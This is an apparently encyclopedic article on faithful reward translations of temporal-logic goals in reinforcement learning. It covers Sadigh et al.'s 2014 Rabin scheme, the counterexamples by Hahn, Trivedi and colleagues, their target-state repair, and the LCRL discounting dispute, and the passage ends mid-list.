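# Ashutosh Trivedi's critique of automata-based rewards for temporal-logic reinforcement learning

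## From temporal logic to rewards: the Rabin scheme of 2014

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and, over many trials, changes its behaviour to increase the total. Many goals do not come as numbers. For example, "Keep returning to the charging station and never enter the stairwell" describes an endless course of events. Temporal logic, a language computer scientists use to specify how systems should behave over time, can express this goal exactly, but to train an agent on it, somebody must first turn the formula into rewards. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about when an agent that collects as much of the derived reward as it can also achieves the goal as reliably as it can.

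Ashutosh Trivedi, who has pressed this question in a series of papers, is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder. His university profile lists his fields as formal methods, reinforcement learning, game theory and software analysis. He and his Boulder colleague Fabio Somenzi want designers to state requirements in logic and have software translate them into rewards, because people who write reward functions by hand often get them wrong.

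Trivedi's own example, in CU Boulder's *Trivedi seeks to democratize artificial intelligence through CAREER award* (2022), is dog training, where a reward at the wrong moment teaches the dog to bark when it sees food. In software, the same mistake could damage a power grid or bring racial bias into home loan decisions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025), which Trivedi and Somenzi co-wrote, calls hand-crafted rewards tedious and error-prone and prefers a formal language with only one reading. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), who are outside the group, agree. Their *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reward function has to both state what the agent should accomplish and guide it there. For a warehouse robot, stating the task takes one line of logic (eventually reach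 the target, always avoid obstacles), while guiding the robot means deciding how many points to deduct for a collision.

All of this assumes that the translation is correct. If it is not, the designer is arguably worse off than before, because automating the step was supposed to let them stop worrying about it.

### One goal, two policies

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the fixed probabilities of moving to each next state after each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is positional if it depends only on the current state and does not randomise.

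Jothimurugan and colleagues use an MDP with four states. The agent starts in s0, the only state where its choice matters. Action a1 leads to s1 or s3 with probability one half each. Action a2 leads to a waiting state, s2, from which the agent moves to s1 with a small probability ε at each step. The agent cannot leave s1 or s3.

Now suppose s1 is labelled g, for "good", and the agent must visit g infinitely often. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for statements about infinite runs. F means "at some point", G means "at every point from now on", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". The goal here is GF g, which means that at every point, the agent will still visit g later. (FG g is stronger and requires that g hold forever from some point on.) LTL formulas belong to a larger family, the omega-regular objectives, which covers every requirement on infinite runs that a finite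 automaton can check.

The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run under it meets the objective. It is 0.5 for the gamble and 1 for waiting, so waiting is the right policy. Waiting succeeds with probability 1 however small ε is, because the agent gets a new chance to leave s2 at every step and eventually does.

A reward learner sees something else. Suppose it earns 1 for every step in s1 and maximises the discounted reward, the sum in which the reward at step t counts γ^t times, for a discount factor γ below 1. Jothimurugan and colleagues work out both values:

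- gamble: γ / (2(1 − γ))
- wait: εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + εγ))

Waiting is better only if γ exceeds 1/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.990, and the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Discounted reward, γ = 0.98 | Discounted reward, γ = 0.999 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble (a1) | 0.5 | 24.5 | 499.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait (a2) | 1 | 16.1 | 908.1 | 1 |

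At γ = 0.98, the learner correctly maximizes its discounted sum of rewards by gambling. Delay changes this sum but does not affect whether the formula is satisfied.

The last column gives the average reward, the long-run reward per step, which ignores any finite delay. In a finite MDP, a policy that is best for all discount factors close enough to 1 also has the best average. Kazemi and colleagues think the average suits endless tasks better. They argue that a discount factor near 1 makes learning slow and unstable, and that how near it has to be depends on probabilities the agent does not know (here, on ε). But convergence guarantees for average-reward methods typically require that every state be reachable from every other under some policy, and the four-state example does not meet this requirement because two of its states have no exit.

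Average reward also doesn't always rank policies as the formula does. Suppose one policy is certain to hit its target every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 chance of hitting it at every step and a 0.5 chance of never hitting it. The second has five times the average reward, 0.5 against 0.1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) insist in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the first is better for an omega-regular objective, because how often the agent collects reward doesn't matter.

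If the transition probabilities are known, graph algorithms can compute the best satisfaction probability directly, without rewards. Rewards become useful when the probabilities are unknown and the agent must learn by trying. The agent can estimate the probabilities and then solve the estimated MDP (model-based learning), or it can learn the value of each action directly from experience, as the classic algorithm Q-learning does (model-free learning). Hahn and colleagues aim for model-free learning because it lets a designer use the translated goal with existing algorithms without changing them.

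### Automata as memory

A reward that depends only on the state cannot express every goal. In another example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, an agent must go to a place t and then come back. Along the way, the right reward depends on whether the agent is going or returning, which the state does not show.

An automaton supplies the missing memory by reading the run's labels one by one and updating its state. If s3 in the small example is also labelled b, for "bad", and the run must never contain b, the goal becomes GF g ∧ G¬b. Three automaton states are enough: one for "no g just now", one for "g just now", and a trap that the automaton enters after b and never leaves. The product MDP pairs each state of the MDP with a state of the automaton. Here it has twelve states, six of which the agent can reach. A positional policy on the product corresponds to a finite-memory policy on the original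 MDP.

What remains is to say which infinite runs count as successes. Two conditions matter in this dispute.

- Under a Büchi condition, a run is accepting if it takes certain marked transitions infinitely often.
- A Rabin condition is a list of pairs (B, G). A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often.

The Büchi condition is simpler and looks more like a reward, because it requires something good to keep happening. But deterministic Büchi automata, which have exactly one move for each label, cannot express every omega-regular objective; the standard example is FG g. Deterministic Rabin automata can express them all, and so can nondeterministic Büchi automata, in which some labels allow a choice of moves. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a sequence of labels if some way of making the choices leads to acceptance.

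That "some way" causes a problem in an MDP because it allows choices made with knowledge of the entire future, whereas an agent in the product MDP must make the automaton's choices as it goes along. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Büchi automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's, but in which each move amounts to a guess about the next letter. If a fair coin generates the letters, the true satisfaction probability is 1, because the automaton accepts every sequence. But the product MDP yields 0, because the chance of guessing right forever is 0.

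The best probability of an accepting run in the product never exceeds the best satisfaction probability, but it can fall short of it. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if the two are equal in every MDP. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) informally describes this as requiring that the automaton's nondeterministic choices never prevent a player from maximising the probability of an accepting run.

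Deterministic automata are trivially good for MDPs. The other important class is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). Its initial part has no accepting transitions, its final part is deterministic, and a run cannot return from the final part to the initial one. A run therefore has no choices left once it has taken an accepting transition. LDBAs can express all omega-regular objectives, and the usual constructions produce ones that are good for MDPs, but not every LDBA is. Suppose the goal is that the run eventually shows only a's or eventually shows only b's. An LDBA that makes the agent choose between the two at the first step recognises the same sequences as one that lets it wait until the MDP has settled into one or the other, but only the one that allows waiting gives the right probability.

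Even with a suitable automaton, the acceptance condition still has to be turned into a numerical reward. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues call a reward scheme faithful if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. They also want it to be effective, so that ordinary algorithms learn good policies quickly. An ineffective scheme wastes computing time, but an unfaithful one can lead even a flawless learner to the wrong policy, as the discounted reward did in the four-state example at γ = 0.98.

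### One reward function per Rabin pair

The first translation of omega-regular objectives into rewards came from Berkeley, where Dorsa Sadigh, Eric Kim, Samuel Coogan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia wanted to control systems such as traffic lights without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. Earlier methods for LTL goals needed a known model to compute the sets of product states in which an agent can stay for ever. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) replaced that computation with rewards.

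They translate the LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which sidesteps the guessing problem, and form the product MDP. For each Rabin pair i they then define a separate reward function on the product states:

- w_G > 0 in states belonging to G_i
- w_B < 0 in states belonging to B_i
- 0 everywhere else

The learner runs once for each pair and maximises the discounted reward for that pair alone, so n pairs produce n policies. A check then determines which policies, if any, satisfy the formula with probability 1. It finds the recurrent classes under each policy, which are the sets of states that the agent never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting, and tests whether each class meets the Rabin condition. Standard graph algorithms do this efficiently.

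The small example has one pair, with "g just now" as G and the trap as B. With w_G = 1 and w_B = −1, the gamble leads with equal probability to an endless stream of rewards or an endless stream of penalties, so its value is 0. Waiting has a positive value at every discount factor. The penalty therefore corrects the error caused by discounting, at least when the formula names the bad state. Without the label b, s3 would carry no penalty, and which choice has the higher value would again depend on γ.

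Theorem 1 of the paper generalises from such cases. Suppose that some policy satisfies an LTL formula φ with probability 1 in the given MDP. According to the theorem, there then exist a pair i*, a discount factor γ* in [0, 1) and a penalty w_B* < 0 such that any algorithm that optimises the expected discounted reward for pair i*, with γ ≥ γ* and w_B ≤ w_B*, will find a policy that satisfies φ with probability 1. Hahn, Trivedi and their co-authors refuted the theorem four years later.

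Sadigh and colleagues offer the appealing intuition that a discount factor close to 1 makes it worthwhile to visit G infinitely often, while a large enough penalty discourages visiting B more than finitely often. Their proof assumes, for contradiction, that a reward-maximising policy fails to satisfy φ. If the policy can end up in a recurrent class without any G state, they argue, it earns nothing above 0 from there, while a satisfying policy's total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and so outweighs any penalties on the way. If the policy instead keeps returning to some B state for ever, a sufficiently large penalty brings its total below that of a satisfying policy, which visits B only finitely often. They fix the penalty first and then move γ towards 1 until both arguments hold together.

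The proof first needs the proposition that, under any satisfying policy, all recurrent classes must satisfy the same Rabin pair. The paper omits the proof of this proposition, saying that it readily follows from the definition.

Even taken at face value, the theorem shows only that γ* and w_B* exist. It gives no method for finding them, and both depend on the unknown probabilities. It also concerns the optimal policy, but Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that online learning in general MDPs has no hard guarantee of reaching the optimum, because the agent must divide its time between exploring and exploiting what it knows.

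### The grid and the traffic lights

The algorithm that Sadigh and colleagues used in their experiments is not strictly model-free, although later papers credit them with the first model-free approach. It estimates transition probabilities from counts of observed transitions and uses them to update the value of each state. Product states with the same MDP state share these estimates, which speeds up learning. If the agent breaks a safety rule, the automaton is stuck in a state from which no positive reward is reachable, so the algorithm resets the automaton and continues. It also resets the automaton after a set time if the agent is making no progress.

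The first test is a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent must visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter region C. The agent has four actions, one for each diagonal direction. "Upper right", for instance, moves it right with probability 0.4 and up with probability 0.4, and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. The product MDP has 150 states and one Rabin pair. The reward was 500, the penalty −500 and the discount factor 0.98. The agent acted at random while learning, over 600 trials with a reset every 200 steps. According to the paper, which includes a sample path of 1,000 steps, the algorithm converged to a satisfying policy. The theorem covers this example because some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, although no policy satisfies it on every possible run, since the agent might never move.

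The more ambitious example is a traffic network with two signalled intersections and four stretches of road, where each time step lasts 15 seconds. The state combines the queue lengths, divided into intervals, with the last signal setting, which gives 320 states. The formula requires that the queues on the two east-west roads eventually stay at 30 vehicles or fewer, that each north-south queue drop to 10 or fewer again and again, and that one of the north-south roads, once it has a green light, keep it for at least three steps, long enough for pedestrians to cross. The automaton for this formula has 37 states and again one pair, so the product has 11,840 states.

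Sadigh and colleagues compare three controllers. The first switches the lights every three steps and fails to satisfy the formula, because the queue on the second east-west road stays above 30. The second, which is optimal for an approximate model of the traffic, does much better but still does not satisfy it. The third is the second controller adjusted by reinforcement learning on the true traffic dynamics, and it "empirically often satisfies" the formula. They add that one should not expect success on every run, because a controller that achieves it may not exist.

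Both case studies are encouraging, but they don't test the distinctive part of the scheme. Each has a single Rabin pair, so neither tests the choice between pairs. In the grid, the penalty was also no larger than the reward, so that run is weak evidence about the effect of large penalties.

The traffic example also lies partly outside the theorem, which does not cover goals that no policy can achieve with probability 1. For such goals, Sadigh and colleagues claimed only that their method finds reasonable strategies, based on their experiments. They conjectured that, given suitable weights, it finds the policy with the highest satisfaction probability. If the conjecture proved false, they hoped to identify fragments of LTL for which it holds.

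## The counterexamples of 2018 and 2019, and the repair

The conjecture and the theorem were both false. In October 2018, Hahn and colleagues posted a preprint with two small MDPs in which the Rabin rewards favour a policy that can fail, although another policy succeeds with probability 1. The paper appeared at the TACAS conference in 2019. Its authors are Ernst Moritz Hahn, Mateo Perez, Sven Schewe, Fabio Somenzi, Ashutosh Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak. Three were then in Liverpool and three in Boulder. They list their names alphabetically, so nobody can credit any part of this joint work to Trivedi alone.

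They first restate the theorem in terms of average reward: for some Rabin pair, and for every large enough ratio of penalty to reward, maximising the average produces a satisfying policy. The theorem actually implies only that at least one policy with the best average satisfies the formula. This difference doesn't affect the counterexamples, because in both of them every satisfying policy has a strictly lower average than some failing one.

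### Two goals and one reward at a time

The first example is a grid of four cells, two by two. In every cell the agent can *rest*, which keeps it where it is, or *go*, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. It starts in a corner. The neighbour in the same row carries the label g0, the neighbour in the same column carries g1, and the cell diagonally opposite carries b. The formula is

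[(FG g0) ∨ (FG g1)] ∧ G¬b

The agent must eventually stay on g0 forever or on g1 forever, and must never touch b. It can do this with probability 1 by going once, which lands it on one of the two good cells, and then resting there.

The Rabin automaton for this formula has two pairs, one for each way to succeed. FG g0 allows only finitely many steps without g0, so those steps must be in the first pair's set B. The first reward function therefore rewards the agent for resting on g0 and penalises it for resting on g1, although the two cells are equivalent under the formula. A learner that maximises this reward rests if it lands on g0 and goes again if it lands on g1. Going again takes it back to the start with probability 1 − p and onto b with probability p.

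Let x be the probability that this learner ends up on g0. It gets there at once with probability p, and with probability (1 − p)² it moves to g1 and back and starts over. So x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). For the second pair the roles are reversed, and the corresponding probability y satisfies y = (1 − p) + p²y, so y = 1/(1 + p). At p = 1/2 both probabilities are 2/3, so whichever pair the designer picks, the policy with the highest reward hits the bad cell one time in three.

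A heavier penalty does not help. Let r be the reward and c the penalty, and assume that the automaton's trap state also gives a penalty of c per step. Under the first reward function, the correct policy averages pr − (1 − p)c and the learner's wrong policy averages xr − (1 − x)c. The wrong policy is therefore ahead by (x − p)(r + c), which is positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and grows with c. If the trap state has no penalty, the wrong policy does even better.

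The final check in the 2014 method would show that both learned policies fail. But a designer who trusted the theorem would then conclude that no policy satisfies the formula with certainty. Hahn and colleagues conclude that one cannot select a Rabin pair ahead of time. In this example, the agent learns which pair it can satisfy only after its first move.

### A safe policy that earns less

One might hope that the scheme at least works for goals with a single pair. The second example has one pair with an empty B, so it is really a deterministic Büchi condition, and the formula is G¬b ∧ GF g. From the starting cell, one action puts the agent on a safe round trip on which it takes an accepting transition every second step. The other action is a gamble. With probability p the agent reaches a cell where it can take an accepting transition at every step from then on, and with probability 1 − p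 it lands on b and has failed. (A figure caption in the preprint sends the unlucky gambler to a harmless cell labelled g; the published version corrects this.)

With a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the safe policy averages 1/2 and the gamble averages p, so the learner gambles when p is above 1/2. At p = 0.6, it accepts a 40% risk of failure even though the safe policy is certain to succeed.

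Discounting with a factor near 1 leads to the same choice. The safe policy is worth γ/(1 − γ²) and the gamble pγ/(1 − γ), so the learner prefers the gamble when p exceeds 1/(1 + γ). For p = 0.6, it chooses correctly when γ is below 2/3 and wrongly when γ is above 2/3. Raising the discount factor therefore causes the error here, although it fixed the error in the four-state example with the waiting state.

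B is empty in this counterexample, but a designer could put the automaton's trap state in it. The automaton would still accept exactly the same runs, because a run in the trap never takes an accepting transition. Hahn and his co-authors do not consider this version. The gamble would then average pr − (1 − p)c against r/2 for the safe policy, so the safe policy would have the higher average once c/r exceeds (p − 1/2)/(1 − p). The required ratio is 0.25 at p = 0.6, 4 at p = 0.9 and 49 at p = 0.99. Equal rewards and penalties, as in the 2014 grid experiment, suffice only up to p = 0.75. Still, some finite penalty works for every p below 1, and the theorem guaranteed only that such a penalty exists.

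The example refutes the theorem as written, since the theorem covers any Rabin automaton for the formula, but a small change to the automaton avoids the problem. The problem returns if b is dropped from the formula, leaving GF g, and the bad cell becomes an unlabelled dead end. In the usual automaton for GF g, B is empty because a satisfying run may leave g infinitely often. The gamble still succeeds with probability p and still averages p, but now there is no penalty to raise. The second fault is therefore real, though the published example is not the most robust illustration of it.

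Kazemi and colleagues prove that a goal can be correctly translated to average reward if no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it and the agent can get from any state of the MDP to any other. The published example breaks the first condition, because a single b violates the goal, and the variant breaks the second, because the agent cannot leave the dead end.

### Where the 2014 proof goes wrong

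The appendix with the proof of Theorem 1 contains a separate error for each example.

By definition, a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if almost every run satisfies some Rabin pair, and different runs may satisfy different pairs. The proposition that Sadigh and colleagues left unproved also requires all recurrent classes under the policy to satisfy the same pair. In the four-cell grid, the correct policy has two recurrent classes, resting on g0 and resting on g1, and they satisfy no common pair. The proof fixes a single pair at the outset, so it fails for goals like this one.

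This error is harmless for a goal with one pair, but the gamble example shows another. When a reward-maximising policy can end up in a recurrent class without any G state, the proof compares rewards from a state s in that class. According to the proof, a satisfying policy would earn more from s, contradicting the first policy's optimality. But in the example s is the trap, where no policy earns any reward. The safe policy satisfies the formula because it never enters the trap. If it started there, it would earn no more than the gambling policy, so there is no contradiction.

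The policies should have been compared at the starting state, where the intuition behind the proof also fails. As γ approaches 1, the safe policy's total reward and the gambler's both grow without limit, and the gambler's grows faster when p is above 1/2.

The penalty part of the proof has a similar error. It assumes that if a bad policy gets stuck in a B state, a satisfying policy would eventually leave that state for good, which is impossible if the state is a trap. So the 2014 proof does not establish that a large penalty produces the right policy, even in the version of the gamble where it does.

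### Who else was affected

Hahn and colleagues say, without giving a separate counterexample, that Hiromoto and Ushio's 2015 extension of the Rabin scheme can also miss the optimal policy and underestimate the satisfaction probability. The 2019 version of their paper adds that the second fault also affects LCRL, a method that uses LDBAs instead of Rabin automata.

Ushio's group later also used a different kind of automaton. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, translate the formula into a limit-deterministic automaton with several accepting sets and extend it to record which sets the run has already visited.

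Although they criticized the 2014 work, Hahn and colleagues write in their 2020 paper on faithful rewards that it "opened the door" to reinforcement learning for temporal properties. They also note that there was still no direct translation from Rabin automata to rewards. Later work proved that no memoryless translation can be faithful. Their software, described in *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), offers the Rabin scheme as an option, with a warning that it may produce suboptimal policies. Users can test the warning with the tool's model checker, which computes the learned policy's true satisfaction probability.

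### The repair: a target state

The repair starts by replacing the Rabin automaton with an LDBA that is good for MDPs, which removes the first fault. In the four-cell grid, such an automaton lets the agent wait until it has landed before committing to "g0 for ever" or "g1 for ever". The agent now chooses between the goals through an action during the run, a choice the designer previously had to make before training.

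Hahn and colleagues change the product MDP, because rewarding each accepting transition would leave the second fault in place. The learner would still prefer to collect the rewards quickly. They add a target state t and choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ. The learner maximises the probability of ever reaching t.

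This works because a run under a fixed positional policy eventually settles in some recurrent class with probability 1. If that class contains an accepting transition, the agent keeps taking it, has a new chance of reaching t each time, and gets there with probability 1, whether accepting transitions come every step or every thousand steps. If the class contains none, the agent can no longer reach t.

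The only distortion comes from accepting transitions that the agent takes before it settles. They can send a run to t that would later have failed. For a policy σ, let a be its satisfaction probability in the product, P its probability of reaching t, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before it settles. Each of these transitions adds at most 1 − ζ to the chance of reaching t undeservedly, so

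a ≤ P ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f

Theorem 3 of the paper follows from this bound. It states that there is a threshold ζ′ below 1 such that, for every ζ above ζ′ and from every state, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof uses the fact that a finite product has only finitely many positional policies, so there is a positive gap δ in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the best suboptimal one, and f has a largest value f_max. If ζ′ is chosen so that (1 − ζ′)f_max is smaller than δ, a suboptimal policy with satisfaction probability a reaches t with probability less than a + δ. This is at most the best policy's satisfaction probability, and the best policy reaches t at least that often, so the suboptimal policy cannot maximise the probability of reaching t.

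Under the reduction, the safe policy reaches t with probability 1 and the gamble reaches it with probability p. This holds for every ζ because neither policy takes an accepting transition before it settles.

Like the discount factor and penalty of 2014, the threshold ζ′ depends on quantities that the learner does not know. If the gap δ were 0.01 and some policy took 20 accepting transitions on average before settling, the proof would require a ζ above 0.9995. But a policy reaches t with probability 1 only if it satisfies the objective with probability 1, so whenever certain success is possible, every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right answer in theory. The 2014 theorem was meant to cover this case, and the new result needs no unknown constants for it.

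### Learning with the target state

A separate program, which Hahn and his co-authors call an interpreter, tracks the automaton's state as the agent acts, so the learner never has to build the modified MDP. When the automaton takes an accepting transition, the interpreter, with probability 1 − ζ, gives a reward and ends the episode. It also offers the automaton's nondeterministic choices to the agent as extra actions. The agent can then learn with any ordinary model-free algorithm. In their experiments, they used Q-learning without discounting, so that each learned value directly estimates a satisfaction probability.

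To get a policy from these values, the tool chooses evenly at random among all actions with the highest value, because always choosing the same one can fail. Suppose the product has one state with two loops, one accepting and one not. Both actions have value 1, because taking the non-accepting loop once does not prevent the agent from succeeding later. But an agent that always broke the tie in favour of that loop would never succeed.

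The preprint reports results for 21 models with between 3 and 122 states. The models include both counterexamples, the 5 × 5 grid from 2014, and a 122-state version of the traffic network, which originally had 320 states. In all four, the learner found a policy with satisfaction probability 1, and the model checker confirmed it. This is good evidence that the method works on small problems, but weaker evidence for the general theorem, because the best achievable probability was below 1 in only two of the 21 models, and in the others any ζ is correct in principle. The published version tests a somewhat different set and reports one policy that fell short of the optimum by 0.01, in a model where many policies have almost the same value.

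A model called *deferred* shows why the qualifier "in principle" matters. It has 41 states and a single decision between two chains. Chain a has accepting transitions all along the way but ends in a part with none, while chain b has none along the way but ends in an accepting part. Choosing b succeeds with probability 1, and choosing a always fails. Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of length 80 at different values of ζ and averaged five runs for each value.

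At low ζ, the learner gave the two chains equal value estimates, so it mixed them and the resulting policy succeeded half the time. As ζ rose, the success probability jumped from 0.5 to 1 when the learner could distinguish the two values. The estimate for chain a kept falling after that and reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

This does not contradict the theorem, since the exact value of b is higher at every ζ, but the difference can be too small for the learner to detect. If chain a has about 20 accepting transitions, which would fit the size of the model, an agent on it reaches t with probability 1 − ζ²⁰. This probability is 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, about 0.18 at 0.99 and 0.002 at 0.9999. The learner can choose correctly once the difference between a and b is detectable, but estimating the satisfaction probability well requires a much higher ζ.

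The choice of automaton also affects learning. In a test with the goal FG x ∨ GF y, Hahn and colleagues compared two automata that are both good for MDPs. The model had 108 decision nodes in two long chains, and the agent followed one chain at random. On one, the agent saw mostly x for a long time and then only y; on the other, it saw the reverse. After 2,000 episodes, Q-learning reliably found a policy that succeeds with probability 1 when it used one automaton, but usually learned a policy that succeeds half the time when it used the other, because the agent committed too early during the long misleading stretch.

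A high ζ delays the reward. The agent takes an average of 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions to receive anything, or 100 at ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their reduction gives rewards very late and needs long episodes. They propose keeping the target state but giving a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it leads to t. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, so the chance of reaching t is 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions, and the two versions rank all policies identically. In the gamble with p = 0.6 and ζ = 0.99, the safe policy has an expected total reward of 100 and the gamble 60, however fast either collects its rewards.

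The agent now gets feedback from the first accepting transition onwards, but its total reward varies widely between episodes, as Hahn and colleagues later pointed out. Even the safe policy, whose total reward averages 100, has a standard deviation of almost 100.

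## The dispute with LCRL over discounting

Three Oxford researchers, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, replaced the Rabin automaton with an LDBA before Trivedi's group did. Their paper, *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (January 2018), came nine months before the preprint with the counterexamples. It presented their method, LCRL, as the first model-free algorithm that learns to satisfy a temporal-logic property in an unknown MDP.

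The Oxford group objected to Rabin automata on practical grounds. In the worst case, a deterministic Rabin automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. An LDBA is only exponential for formulas with no "until" inside an "always", and about as large as a Rabin automaton for other formulas. The group also said that a separate reward function for each Rabin pair complicates the implementation. On the 5 × 5 grid from 2014, its LDBA had three states instead of six, which halved the product to 75 states. The group reported the same trajectories after 50 iterations, compared with the 600 that Sadigh and colleagues had used.

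The LCRL group accepted the 2014 proof about Rabin rewards for policies that succeed with probability 1, and objected only that it did not cover other policies. Trivedi's group stopped using Rabin automata because the proof was false.

### Rewarding what is still missing

LCRL uses LDBAs with several accepting sets, and an accepting run must visit every set infinitely often. To keep the agent from collecting rewards at one set and ignoring the rest, LCRL maintains a list of the sets that still earn a reward, called the accepting frontier. For example, an LDBA for the goal GF A ∧ GF B can have one accepting set for A and one for B.

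1. The frontier starts with both sets.
2. The agent reaches A and earns a reward. The frontier function removes A's set, which leaves only B's.
3. Further visits to A earn nothing.
4. The agent reaches B and earns a reward. B's set was the last one left, so the function refills the frontier with every set except B's.
5. Now only A pays.

Taken literally, this definition would leave the frontier empty after the first reward when there is only one accepting set. The LCRL software instead restores the full list, so the agent receives a reward on every visit to that set. The calculations below assume the software's rule.

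The frontier is a form of memory, but LCRL keeps it outside the product MDP, where the learner cannot observe it. This does no harm if the automaton's state always determines the frontier. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) includes a proposition to that effect in its 2023 text, but the proposition does not hold for every automaton of the kind the paper describes. For example, a corridor might have A at one end, B at the other and an unlabelled cell in the middle, with an automaton that records only the current label. In the middle cell, the automaton is in the same state whether the agent has come from A or from B, although the frontier differs. A positional policy on this product always turns the same way there, so it never alternates between A and B. An automaton that also records which goal is due next avoids the problem, and Oura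 and colleagues use automata with this kind of memory.

### Two theorems, one of them false

LCRL runs Q-learning in episodes that restart from the initial state. Its guarantees require a finite MDP and the usual conditions for Q-learning, including trying every action in every state infinitely often. According to the first theorem, if some policy satisfies the property with probability above 0, LCRL will find such a policy in the limit. This is a much weaker requirement than in the 2014 theorem. According to the second theorem, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability.

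Hahn and colleagues' safe policy and gamble separate the two theorems. Let the gamble succeed with probability 0.9 and then accept at every step, while the safe policy is certain to accept at every second step. If the first acceptance comes immediately and each one pays 1, a constant discount factor of 0.99 gives these values:

- gamble: 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90
- safe policy: 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the 2018 experiments, the values are 9 and about 5.3. The learner prefers the gamble at every constant discount factor above about 0.11.

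This does not contradict the first theorem, because the gamble satisfies the property with probability above 0. For a single accepting set, that theorem holds if the discount factor is close enough to 1. A policy that always fails collects a bounded number of rewards on average, while a satisfying policy's total grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. But the second theorem is false under a constant discount.

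The 2018 proof of the second theorem relies on the claim that, for any discount factor, the expected discounted reward is a positive constant times the satisfaction probability. But this multiplier varies with the policy, and is 100 for the gamble and about 50 for the safe policy. In the 2023 text, Hasanbeig and colleagues make the multiplier depend only on the state, and infer it from the expected reward being bounded. However, both values in the example are bounded and their multipliers still differ.

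### The charge and the reply

The claim that the second fault also affects LCRL appears in the 2019 conference paper but not in the October 2018 preprint. Hahn and colleagues made the point more mildly in their 2020 paper on faithful rewards, where they wrote that a constant discount is "not technically correct" but "usually works and provides good results in practice", and cited a newer LCRL paper from 2019.

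Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues at Duke University also criticised the 2018 version. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they warn that LCRL might fail to converge to a policy that succeeds with probability 1 when the product has non-accepting components. They give no counterexample of their own and knew the work of Trivedi's group, so their warning is a second opinion rather than a separate refutation.

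Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues reply directly in the newer LCRL paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019). They say their critics overlooked that the algorithm is episodic and allows a discount factor of 1, and they refer to an appendix for the proof.

The 2018 algorithm was episodic, but its definition required a discount factor below 1, so the reply's point about discounting does not fit the version that existed when the critics first wrote. Using episodes without discounting also does not by itself reverse the ranking. In an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps, the gamble earns 900 on average and the safe policy earns 500. Without a limit on episode length, both expected totals are infinite and cannot rank the policies.

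The two sides also disagree about credit. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim the first use of LDBAs in model-free learning for LTL, and say another group has since "taken up" their work with a different automaton and a reward that requires extra states in the product. The description fits the target-state method of Trivedi's group, and the 2023 text repeats the claim. Bozkurt and colleagues agree that LCRL had the first reward function based on an LDBA. It is less clear whether Trivedi's group built on LCRL, since Hahn and Schewe had already co-written a 2015 paper on model checking with such automata.

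Hahn and colleagues claim the first faithful translation of omega-regular objectives for model-free learning. Both claims can be true, because LCRL used the automaton first but its constant discount made the translation unfaithful. The broader claim to the first model-free algorithm depends on whether the 2014 method, which estimated transition probabilities, counts as model-free.

Hasanbeig and colleagues, on the LCRL side, also object to the rival automaton because it has only one accepting set, which they expect to cause a state-space explosion for complex formulas. The standard conversion from several accepting sets to one multiplies the number of automaton states by roughly the number of sets. This increase matters, but it is not exponential. The conversion also puts into the automaton the memory that LCRL stores outside it, in the frontier.

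### Discounting only after a reward

A simple fix is to discount after each reward instead of after each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gamble is still worth 90, but the safe policy is now worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, however long the agent waits between rewards. Both sides of the dispute and the Duke group arrived at versions of this idea.

Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors, γ and a smaller γ_B:

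- in an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B, and the discount for the next step is γ_B
- in any other state, it earns nothing, and the discount is γ

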